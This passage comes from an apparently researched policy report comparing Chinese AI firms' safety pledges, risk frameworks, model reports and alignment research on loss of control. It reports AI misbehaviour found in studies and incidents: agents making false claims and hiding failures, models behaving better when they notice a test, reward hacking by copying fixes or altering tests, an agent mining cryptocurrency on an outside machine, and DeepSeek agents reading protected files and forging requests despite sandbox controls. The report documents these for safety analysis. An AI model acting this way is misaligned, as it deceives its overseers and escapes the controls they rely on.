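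The names of MiniMax and 01.AI appeared three days before the French summit opened, so the companies joined with little time left to publish a framework by the deadline.

### The Chinese pledge

The second pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a group of companies with close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank under the industry ministry. The 17 signatories are Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance, China Mobile, China Telecom, DeepSeek, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, MiniMax, SenseTime, Tencent, Zhipu, 01.AI and the security company 360. The English version (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024) lists them by their registered names, which can be hard to recognise. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu", while ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano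 Engine.

The signatories made six commitments: to set up safety teams under a named leader, test their models, protect data, secure their hardware and software, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and research "frontier" safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called this the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

Singer thinks the Chinese text draws directly on the Seoul commitments, since some of the wording is identical. But the two differ on the points that matter most for loss of control.

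| Subject | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | AIIA commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Across development and deployment, by a dedicated team |
| Testing | Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults | Red-teaming before each release or update, with attention to fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
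| Thresholds | Each company sets the level of severe risk it would find intolerable | Each company sets "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Duty to stop | No development or deployment if the risks stay above the thresholds | None |
| Publication | A framework on severe risks, by February 2025 | Safety measures, and each model's abilities, limits and risks, with no date |
| Data and infrastructure | Fewer requirements | Encryption, access controls, attack simulations and an emergency procedure |
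| Open models | No specific clause | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Loss of control | Not named in the clauses on thresholds | Research on "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |

A "baseline" might serve as a threshold, but companies that signed the Chinese pledge did not promise any specific action when a model crosses one. In the self-copying example, an AIIA signatory that tested for the fault before release would probably find it. The company would then have to decide for itself whether to fix the model, release it with a warning, or release it as is.

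The AIIA and Seoul commitments differ more for a model that is never released. AIIA signatories promised to manage risks throughout development, but they tied testing to releases and updates. It is therefore unclear whether the pledge required Alibaba to test during its month of automated self-improvement, which took place inside the company. The Seoul text explicitly mentions training, although "as appropriate" also leaves room for judgement.

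Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive while it wanted to reassure technology companies after its earlier crackdown. That would explain why the text borrowed so much from Seoul but left out the most demanding part.

### What *anquan* means in the pledge

China Media Project suspected that the signatories were mainly promising political security. The six commitments do not mention political content, ideology or "core socialist values". Most of them concern data protection, hacking and reliability, so *anquan* in the title mostly has its ordinary engineering sense. The suspicion has some basis, though, because each company chooses its own baseline and could choose the national standard, which puts political content first.

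Only the sixth commitment comes close to addressing loss of control. Signatories agreed to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in new applications, such as agents and robots. Nobody defined "uncontrollable elements", which would include an agent that ignores an instruction to stop, but also a delivery robot with a faulty brake. On a generous reading, the commitment places the signatories at step 2, because it treats machines escaping control as a possibility for researchers to study.

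In July 2025 CAICT and other institutions presented a revised text of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the first five commitments unchanged. The sixth no longer mentioned agents, robots or "uncontrollable elements". Instead, companies would strengthen their assessment of the "abuse" of AI systems in frontier fields and high-risk situations. A new seventh commitment covered international cooperation.

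Zhang and colleagues think the new wording may refer to catastrophic misuse. Even on that generous reading, it puts more emphasis on misuse than the old wording did and no longer mentions loss of control. The change is odd because concern about loss of control was growing elsewhere at the same conference. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed China's top leaders on AI that April, warned there that an AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human prediction and control.

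The December 2024 pledge slightly supported placing Alibaba at step 2 of the scale. The revised version does not, so the case for step 2 has to rest on the company's research into misaligned models.

Some of the alliance's later guidance comes closer to a duty to stop. In early 2026 many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and a national cybersecurity agency warned that the agent might misunderstand its users and delete all their emails. According to Zhang and colleagues, the alliance then advised organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down any risk as soon as they found it. This is a practical step against a minor form of loss of control, but it was aimed at organisations running agents rather than companies deciding whether to build more capable ones.

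### Who kept the Seoul promise

The Seoul pledge is easier to check than most because signatories promised to publish a framework by a set date. Zhang and colleagues found that the three Chinese signatories and five of the 17 others had not published one. By December 2025, 12 companies worldwide had published frameworks.

The number of companies in default depends on what counts as a framework. METR (2025) noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents in response to the Seoul commitments, but left them out of its comparison of these policies. Counting those documents would leave fewer non-Chinese companies in default, but Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI would still be in default.

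Zhipu produced a framework with Concordia AI in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline. Until then, it had apparently been releasing models, including GLM-5.3, without publishing the thresholds it had promised. Zhang and colleagues' count is the latest found for MiniMax and 01.AI, so either company may have published a framework since.

DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but in December 2026 it posted a policy that named loss of control as a risk and set conditions for releasing weights. The policy was up for only a day. During that time, DeepSeek did more of what the Seoul signatories had promised than MiniMax or 01.AI, which both signed, is known to have done.

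The comparison with Western companies also needs care, because the law now requires some of them to publish safety frameworks. Since January 2026, California has required every large developer of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. A framework that an American company publishes now is therefore weaker evidence of voluntary concern than one it published in 2024. Chinese regulators require companies to test models before release, mostly for content and security, but have not required such frameworks. Zhang and colleagues recommend that they do.

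Anthropic dropped the most demanding clause in its published framework, an unconditional promise to pause. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually and no single step makes a company stop. The Seoul commitments make no exception for a company that fears its competitors will go ahead, so on a strict reading Anthropic has given itself more freedom than they allow, and Zhipu is not the only company falling short of them.

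### Checking the Chinese pledge

CAICT asked the Chinese signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on what they had done, including how their safety teams were structured and what data they used for testing. It cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples, so the officials running the exercise evidently knew about thresholds, even though the pledge had none.

In July 2025 CAICT and the alliance opened a website with brief summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found them generic and could learn little from them about any individual company. The summaries do not show, for example, whether DeepSeek tests for deception or whether Alibaba's safety team can stop a release.

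The website also listed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models, and Moonshot and StepFun were still absent. Concordia AI found the original 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, still listed, although this does not prove that DeepSeek agreed to the new wording. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) states that DeepSeek was missing from this second round, but the website is better evidence of whether it withdrew.

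DeepSeek may have done more testing than it disclosed. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that it tested its models for self-replication and hacking. Self-replication is a standard test for loss of control, so the company probably took the danger seriously enough to measure it. However, it did not publish the results, despite the pledge's promise of transparency.

### Open letters

Researchers and executives have also signed statements as individuals. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it. In October 2025 another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. A letter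 called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026.

The searches for this report did not reach the lists of signatories, so it is unknown whether anyone from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun or Alibaba signed any of the three letters. It would be unfair to count missing signatures as evidence until someone has checked the lists. The letters ask for very different things. An executive could sign the first and continue as before, as Altman did. An Alibaba executive could not sign the second without rejecting Wu's roadmap, so a missing signature there would add no new information.

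The evidence is better for a fourth statement, the Shanghai Consensus of July 2025. Scientists and policy experts from China and abroad wrote it at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has brought leading Chinese and Western computer scientists together since 2023. They warned of growing evidence that advanced systems "may deceive humans and escape our control", and said some current systems already show the ability and inclination to undermine their makers' safety efforts. They called on frontier developers to provide assurance of safety, and on governments and companies to agree on verifiable red lines.

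Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed it, according to Concordia AI. Its list of signatories also includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, but no executive from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

Zhu's signature is at step 2, well above anything in the reported speeches of StepFun's chief executive, Jiang Daxin. It could count as step 3, since Zhu's own company is one of the developers the statement addresses, but there is no report that he asked StepFun to change anything. StepFun has signed neither pledge. It looked like the least concerned company, yet a founder signed one of the clearest warnings by anyone at a Chinese startup. Jiang's keynote speeches are therefore a poor guide to the views of all its leaders.

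### Is signing only diplomacy?

A sceptic can argue that Chinese companies sign these texts to please their government and reassure foreigners. The preamble to the AIIA commitments supports this, as signatories describe such promises there as "key to earning the trust of the global community". The pledge has been useful for that purpose. In *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, Xu (2026) noted that a major international report on AI safety had cited the 17 companies' commitments. AI Frontiers described the association that relaunched them in 2025 as mainly a channel for talking to foreigners, with no staff or budget of its own.

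Companies in China also have good reason to join when a ministry's think tank invites them. Singer writes that industry initiatives there typically align closely with government priorities, so a signature is weak evidence of what Liang or Yan Junjie privately fears. The same objection applies to Western companies. Fifteen made safety promises to the White House in 2023 at the government's request, and two governments arranged the Seoul commitments.

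The usual reply is that others can still hold a company to a promise it made for diplomatic reasons. This argument fits the Seoul pledge well, because everyone knew what was due and when, so Zhang and colleagues could name the companies that had failed. Whatever its reasons for signing, MiniMax would have difficulty explaining why it joined days before the deadline and then missed it.

Words such as "appropriate" and "realistic" in the AIIA commitments make it almost impossible to show that a company has broken them. A signatory could claim to satisfy the clause on open models by publishing weights with a short warning or by spending months on tests, and the text gives no standard for judging whether either is enough.

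The Chinese pledge may still have more force than its wording suggests, because the alliance's recommendations have turned into law before. Its working groups produced a voluntary industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which Singer says laid the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If this happens again, companies will have to do what they now only promise. But neither version of the current pledge includes thresholds or a duty to stop, so regulators would have to add them.

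## Safety frameworks, model reports and stock-market prospectuses

Longer documents give a better view of a company's worries than pledges negotiated by others, because someone at the company had to decide what to include and what to leave out. Zhipu's most substantial text on severe risks is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which three of its staff wrote with five people from Concordia AI. The two organisations published it in November 2026. The framework does not list loss of control as a risk, but includes it among the limits that should stop a release.

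### Six stages

The framework covers a small group of models, those with downloadable weights whose dangerous abilities approach the best in the world. Tse and colleagues wrote it as a companion to a general document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2026. Many of the general rules assume that a developer can restrict access to a model, watch how people use it and withdraw it. A developer that publishes weights can do none of this, so the companion goes through the same six stages and replaces the rules that no longer work:

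1. Risk identification. The developer lists what could go wrong. The list includes misuse that the developer can no longer see, and accidents, such as a customer who weakens a model's safeguards by retraining it on harmless data.
2. Risk thresholds. The developer sets red lines, which are outcomes nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings.
3. Risk analysis. Testers measure how close the model is to the lines. They should retrain it to remove its safeguards, as a criminal would, and then see what it can do. Researchers at OpenAI did this in 2025 for biological and hacking tasks.
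4. Risk evaluation. The developer puts the model in a zone. In the green zone, it publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in steps or only to vetted users. In the red zone, it suspends the release.
5. Risk mitigation. The developer reduces the danger, preferably by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. Methods that make a trained model forget such material have failed after retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples.
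6. Risk governance. Committees and auditors check the developer's work, and sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, watch for dangerous altered copies.

The paper proposes basing the amount of safety testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive tests and outside audits, while one well below them would need only light checks. DeepSeek and Moonshot make a similar comparison. This approach makes sense for misuse, because a criminal gains little from a weak model if a stronger one is already available. It makes less sense for loss of control, because an AI system that nobody can stop is just as dangerous when a stronger one exists elsewhere.

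### Four dimensions

Tse and colleagues look at four dimensions to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. They could apply these, for example, to a model that is good at finding security holes in hospital software.

The deployment environment covers where the model runs and who supervises it. While a company hosts the model, its staff can notice a customer probing hospital networks and close the account. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without supervision.

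The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. The framework lists four kinds of people, from ordinary users to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. These groups can help one another. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the altered version for ordinary users to download. The framework also lists the model's own misalignment, which is close to loss of control, as a threat source.

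Enabling capability is what the model can do. For open weights, this includes what a well-resourced group could get the model to do by retraining it, even if the model refuses at release.

Societal resilience is how well people can withstand the harm, for example how quickly hospitals repair their software. Publishing weights can help, because the hospitals' security staff can use the model too.

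A model crosses a threshold when its environment, the threats and its abilities together exceed society's resilience. An open model therefore crosses at a lower level of ability than a closed one, but the paper does not quantify the difference. It recommends a holistic judgement instead of a test for each dimension. This is sensible because nobody can measure a country's resilience precisely, but it also leaves a company that is eager to publish free to decide that society is resilient enough.

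### The missing risk

Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control off their list of risks. They write that there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. This is consistent, because the companion deals only with the difference that open weights make. A model that deceives its operators would presumably do so whether they downloaded or rented it. Open weights may even help, because outside researchers can examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception.

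The argument is weaker when something has already gone wrong. A company that hosts a misbehaving model can shut it down for all its customers, but a developer that has published the weights cannot, which seems directly relevant to loss of control. The authors acknowledge that if a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its release, nobody can undo the release. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because there have been too few serious incidents to compare open models with closed ones.

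The thresholds are stricter than the list. The paper adopts the general framework's red lines, including those for loss of control, so a developer who followed its advice would suspend release of any model that crossed one.

They also discuss deceptive alignment, in which a model forms a harmful intention in its internal reasoning while its visible answers look obedient. They want developers to disclose whether a model reasons at length before it answers, whether a monitor reads all of that reasoning or only the answer, and what risks remain. Any of the Chinese companies could follow this advice in its next model report.

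Most developers' frameworks focus on hacking, autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Several developers added sections on misalignment and self-replication in 2025. DeepSeek followed that trend by naming loss of control in its December policy, while Z.ai and Concordia AI left that risk to the other framework.

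### The red lines from Shanghai

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 has red and yellow lines for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion, and loss of control. For a model in the yellow zone, it relies on checking users' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where it runs. It also calls for the developer to have risk committees and review boards.

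Shanghai AI Lab's tests under the framework show which behaviour the loss-of-control lines are meant to catch. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers strategic deception, AI research that escapes supervision, and self-replication, alongside hacking and persuasion. In a hypothetical case, an early warning might be a model that copies itself to another machine when testers give it the means. The unacceptable outcome would be a model that does this on a real network and keeps running after its operators try to stop it.

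In the lab's first round of tests, in July 2025, no model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication and for deception. The lab's thresholds are good evidence of what Chinese researchers consider dangerous, but weak evidence of what a company would give up to avoid those dangers.

### Whether the framework binds Z.ai

The companion framework does not oblige Z.ai to do anything. It is worded as advice ("we recommend", "developers should") and invites others to build on the text. Z.ai does not commit to testing its next GLM model against a loss-of-control red line, or to withholding the weights if the model crosses one.

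The paper presents GLM-5.3 as a good example of a careful release. Z.ai gave vetted security partners access first, widened access later and published the weights last, but it did this to guard against misuse rather than loss of control.

The Seoul commitments asked each company to set its own thresholds, so advice to the whole industry only partly fulfils them. The advice still moves Zhipu from step 1 to step 2 on the concern scale, because its staff helped to name loss of control as a reason to stop a release. DeepSeek reached step 3 because it related the danger to its own models. Zhipu could also reach step 3 by briefly stating that the red lines apply to GLM and identifying who would enforce them.

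Staff of Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax, Tencent and Baidu contributed to a similar text that month, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It defines catastrophic and existential risks mainly in terms of loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous abilities. It treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing, because these already cause harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. But where damage would be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls on developers to set thresholds in advance and to keep the option of shutting a system down.

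The report states that it does not represent the position of any institution, so it can't raise Alibaba or MiniMax on the scale. But people at both companies worked on it, and it describes loss of control plainly. It lists no contributors from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot or StepFun.

### What the model reports test

Labs usually publish a technical report with a new model. Some Western labs also publish a system card, which describes the model's dangers and the tests for them. Chinese labs' reports mostly explain how the company built the model and how well it performs.

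DeepSeek published its fullest safety evaluation with its paper on R1 in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. Its researchers tested how R1 responded to harmful requests in many languages and to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. They rated the model's safety as moderate without DeepSeek's filters, roughly the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with them. They also admitted that stronger reasoning makes a jailbroken model more useful to a criminal, and that retraining can weaken its protections further.

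All these dangers come from users. The evaluation did not test whether R1 would deceive its developers or pursue goals of its own. The version of the paper DeepSeek posted in January 2025 did not include the evaluation, so peer review probably helped to produce it.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the preview of DeepSeek's next flagship model, has no heading on safety in its contents list. The 44 or so pages before the references cover the model's design, training and performance on tasks including Chinese writing, search, office work and coding. The closest heading is on sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents practise during training, and it appears under infrastructure.

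DeepSeek's engineers also write that V4's ability to handle very long texts lays a foundation for "online learning", in which a model keeps learning while people use it. Tests run before release would gradually become less informative about such a model, as with the self-updating models that Eddie Wu wants.

DeepSeek has not published the hacking and self-replication tests that it reportedly ran. According to Chow, in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, Chinese companies do not publish such findings, though American companies do. A private test can still protect the public if a bad result would stop a release, but outsiders can't tell whether it would. Graders such as the Future of Life Institute also give little credit for unpublished tests.

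*GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on its previous generation, cites Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. Labs use such tests to advertise how long their agents can work without help. The results also matter for safety, because an agent that can run a business for months could pursue a mistaken goal for months. A lab that already measures this skill would only need to add tests of what the agent does when its instructions and its goal conflict, or when someone tries to stop it.

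Moonshot published a 47-page technical report with the weights of Kimi K3, according to the newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, placed the model's hacking ability significantly below that of the most recent frontier models. Moonshot published its own hacking result for the later Kimi K3.1 Pro.

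The table compares what is known about each company's tests for four dangers. "Not known" means the company may or may not have run the test.

| Model and source | Hacking | Biological or chemical weapons | Deception | Dangerous autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, *Nature* paper | Responses to harmful requests | Responses to harmful requests | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4, technical report | No heading | No heading | No heading | No heading; agent skills only |
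| GLM-5 and GLM-5.3, report and release | Yes, by outside partners on GLM-5.3 | Not known | Not known | Not known; agent skills only |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, release and outside tests | Yes | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Qwen4-Max, launch announcement | Yes, summary result only | Yes, summary result only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
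| Claude Opus 4.5, system card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SemiAnalysis found that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, so most of the unknown cells would probably turn out to be empty. In the known cells, companies report on hacking most often. A company can advertise a good hacking result, but it could hardly advertise a finding that its model sometimes lies to its developers.

### A Western system card

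Z.ai's engineers knew of a fuller kind of report, because the first reference in GLM-5's report is Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported tests for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and autonomy. The autonomy tests help to assess whether a model could do the work of a junior researcher at the company, which would be an early sign that AI could help to build its own successors. Alibaba also reported on a model doing such work, but presented it as an achievement.

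Anthropic also devoted a long part of the card to alignment. Its researchers looked for deception, sabotage and signs that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. This last check matters for all the other results, because a model that behaves well only when tested would still pass most tests. Tse and colleagues raise the same problem in their advice on testing before release.

System cards have weaknesses too, since the company chooses the tests and grades its own model, and a long list of dangers can make a release look more careful than it was. Anthropic also keeps its models closed, so it has less need to test what happens after someone else retrains them. Still, an outsider who disagrees with Anthropic's conclusions can explain why a particular test was inadequate, which is hardly possible with Alibaba's summary result or DeepSeek's private tests.

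### Prospectuses

A company offering its shares to the public describes itself and its risks to investors in a prospectus. In Hong Kong, investors can claim compensation from the company's directors for untrue statements in a prospectus, and leaving out something important can count as one. American law is similar.

Anthropic's prospectus, as The Korea Times noted, warns investors of existential danger. Legal caution doesn't fully explain the warning, because no shareholder could sue after human extinction. But Anthropic had published similar warnings for years, and its lawyers would not have wanted a prospectus more optimistic than the company's website. The warning mostly confirms a position Anthropic already held, though repeating it to prospective investors took some conviction.

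Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, half a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so their lawyers had less reason than they would have had later to treat runaway agents as a business risk. Neither company had a record of public warnings that its prospectus needed to match. But investors might have wanted to know that neither had yet published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

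A prospectus would rank above step 1 only if it included a risk factor about AI systems escaping human control. The two Hong Kong prospectuses give no basis for moving either company up or down the scale until someone compares them line by line with Anthropic's.

Zhipu's domestic share listing requires another prospectus, which can also be checked for mentions of loss of control. If a version filed after November 2026 omits the risk, the omission would need explaining, because Zhipu's own staff had just told other developers to treat loss of control as a reason to stop a release.

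## What the labs publish on alignment

Managers and lawyers shape a company's frameworks and prospectuses. Fewer people are involved in its research papers, so the papers give a better idea of the problems its engineers run into. Chinese researchers publish a good deal on alignment, but most of them work at universities. The known papers from the AGI companies deal mainly with failures that spoil the training of their next models.

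### Who writes the papers

In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models in the half-year to spring 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. Alignment was the most common topic. Few papers dealt with interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The count ended before DeepSeek released R1 and before Chinese companies began training agents on a large scale. Concordia AI published a new edition in July 2026.

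Concordia AI also identified the research groups behind the papers. It listed every group in which one person was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified. Most were at universities, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, and one was the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Microsoft's Asian research arm and ByteDance also had groups, but ByteDance's safety researchers worked in the United States. None of the groups Concordia AI names is from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun or Alibaba.

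The pattern was much the same a year later. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) listed ten recent technical papers and credited none of them to an AGI company, while three came from Fudan. This is a small sample selected by an editor, but it suggests that the work was going on mostly outside the AGI companies.

This division of labour reflects less badly on the companies than it appears to, because professors, unlike companies, need to publish. The companies also help by releasing model weights for the professors to study.

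### Filters, deception and oversight

The companies have the clearest reason to work on content filters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, because Chinese rules require them to control what their models produce. The rules give them no similar reason to study deception. An early preparatory document for the national standard on generative AI mentioned deception and self-replication, but the drafters removed the reference, and the final version of April 2025 does not include it. Universities also work on filters. Fudan's ReasoningShield screens the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which might contain a harmful plan even if the answer looks harmless.

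Research on deception comes mostly from universities. Yang Yaodong of Peking University and Guo Yike of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology guided a paper on training a model to check its own reasoning for deception as it thinks. The training rewards honest reasoning as well as good answers, and the researchers report 43.8 per cent less deceptive behaviour on their own test. A model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that only looks honest.

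Another Fudan team gave models tasks containing hints that they were part of a safety test, then read the models' reasoning for signs that they had noticed. The more capable models were more likely to behave better when they noticed. If this holds for larger models, good results on safety tests will be weaker evidence of safety with each generation.

Academics have also studied deception in agents that run on the companies' models. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) compares an agent to an employee who hides bad news from the boss. When something blocks its work, the agent may conceal the failure or claim to have done work it has not done. In an experiment reported in The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*, agents competed for a fictional customer's contract. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview or Moonshot's Kimi-K2 made false claims in 88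 per cent of sessions, and those running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84 per cent. When the researchers let the agents learn from earlier rounds, the rate rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models behaved similarly.

The Reuters article *China's AI agents can lie and scheme, just like their US rivals* reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that describe such behaviour in agents running on Chinese models. Many of the experimenters were trying to provoke it. The review found no case of such an agent escaping to the wider internet by itself or evading shutdown.

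Liu and colleagues at the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab reduced the share of misaligned examples in a model's training data and found only marginal gains in honesty. They also tried reminding agents to behave safely, but this gave only superficial protection against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task.

Company researchers have published at least one candid report of misbehaviour by their own agent. ROME's developers, who are linked to Alibaba, reported that the agent had unexpectedly connected to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped it. The disclosure counts in the developers' favour because they could have fixed the fault without reporting it, but it covers a single incident and is not a research programme on deception.

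University groups have also done most of the known work on overseeing models stronger than their overseers. Yang's group at Peking University has studied "weak-to-strong" correction, in which a less capable model helps to correct a more capable one. A Beijing laboratory with "superalignment" in its name proposed in 2025 that people and AI systems should align with each other. Liang Wenfeng and Eddie Wu both expect models to build their own successors, and people would then need some form of this oversight. The searches behind this comparison did not cover papers by staff at Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun, so their absence here is not evidence that they have done no such work.

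### Scoring well without doing the task

Of the companies' alignment work, their work on reward hacking is the easiest to find. Reward hacking arises from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for MIRI, that the scores are only stand-ins for what developers want. For example, developers who want a program that works may score it on whether it passes a set of tests.

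Suppose a developer training an AI agent asks it to fix an old bug in a public software project. A programmer fixed the bug years ago, and the agent copies that fix from the project's records. The tests pass and the agent gets full reward, but the training has reinforced looking up answers rather than finding bugs.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) deals with this problem in Alibaba's model Qwen-Turbo. The research involved training the model itself, so Alibaba staff very probably took part. The first step was an automated review of the agent's attempts, to find behaviour that might let it pass without doing the work, such as retrieving the original fix or altering the tests. For each behaviour, the researchers recorded how often it occurred and how strongly it went with success. They measured the second with the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1:

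φ = (ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here *a* and *b* are the successes and failures when the agent showed the behaviour, and *c* and *d* are the successes and failures when it did not. In an invented example, an agent looked up the original fix in 20 attempts and succeeded in 18 of them, and it succeeded in 40 of the 80 attempts where it did not look up the fix. Then φ is about 0.32, so looking up the fix is correlated with success. Researchers can use this to decide where to look for cheating, but it doesn't prove cheating, because a good programmer also reads a project's history.

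They then ran a monitor during training that reduced the reward for any part of an attempt matching a high-risk pattern. This method punishes only the cheating that the monitor detects. An agent may stop cheating, or it may move to shortcuts that the monitor misses, and the training scores alone won't show which has happened.

In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek explained that it had not used a second AI model to score the answers of R1-Zero, an experimental version, because such a scorer was vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. R1-Zero still exploited loopholes in 13.9 per cent of cases in an outside test of 13 models, summarised in Papernotes' *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, on jobs that require tools, such as searching computer logs. The rate for DeepSeek-V3, which had gone through much less reinforcement learning, was 0.6 per cent. Rates rose as the jobs got longer,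 and models that had hardly cheated began to do so on harder versions.

### DeepSeek's paper on agents

DeepSeek's most revealing work on misbehaviour is a paper about computing infrastructure, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). It describes the system DeepSeek built to run its agents during training and testing. The paper lists more than 100 authors, with Liang last.

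During training, an agent works on a task in a sandbox, where it can read files, run commands and see the results. The system then scores the attempt, for example by running tests. Finally, DeepSeek adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the agent cheats, its score is false, and this adjustment trains the next version to cheat.

The scale makes supervision difficult. One unit of the system has about 160 machines and runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, with more than 380,000 open at once at peak. Huang and colleagues list seven features of this work that shaped their design, including sudden demand for up to 32,000 sandboxes and the need to keep each agent's files while it waits. The sixth is that "agent execution is untrustworthy". They write that agents may corrupt files, exhaust resources or interfere with the system, disrupting their own training or other jobs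 on the same machines.

Yicai's *DeepSeek发新论文！让智能体干活得解决“开工”难题* (2026) gives the fullest press account of what the agents did. Some got answers in unintended ways, such as searching the platform's management files for leftover solutions. After DeepSeek restricted access, some tried to make the contents of protected files readable another way, which could damage the task or shared infrastructure. The AZB also reports that some tried to forge user requests.

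Huang and colleagues responded with several layers of defence. The sandboxes, which run code the model has written, are on a separate network from the valuable computers that run the model, and only one path connects the two. The lightest sandboxes sit inside a virtual machine, so an agent that broke out of its sandbox would still be inside the virtual machine. Researchers can decide for each task which outside sites an agent may reach. Agents can also manage some computing resources themselves and share them with other agents, but no agent can pass on a permission it doesn't have.

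DeepSeek changed its scoring to reduce the rewards for deception, and it monitors agents for new kinds of misbehaviour. According to Yicai, the company concluded that no single mechanism could prevent all misconduct and that its controls solved part of the problem. It plans to keep strengthening the system as its models improve.

The paper's abstract highlights engineering results. The system starts sandboxes with less overhead, uses memory more efficiently and protects jobs that need quick responses. These results don't show how often agents cheated before and after DeepSeek added the controls, the comparison a reader worried about loss of control would most want to see.

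### Reliability or loss of control

There is a strong case for reading the paper as work on reliability. It describes the danger in terms of damaged files and disrupted training, and DeepSeek needs accurate scores to build a good product whatever its engineers think about AGI. The word *untrustworthy* also sounds more dramatic in a newspaper than in computing. Engineers call code untrusted when they haven't checked it, and cloud providers treat their customers' programs this way without suspecting anyone of bad intent.

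ScienceNet's *DeepSeek最新智能体论文：梁文锋署名* (2026) reports that the platform must also cope with ordinary agent errors that can crash a system. This suggests DeepSeek was concerned with anything that breaks a training run, whether or not the agent was cheating. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) also presents the findings as a challenge for model development.

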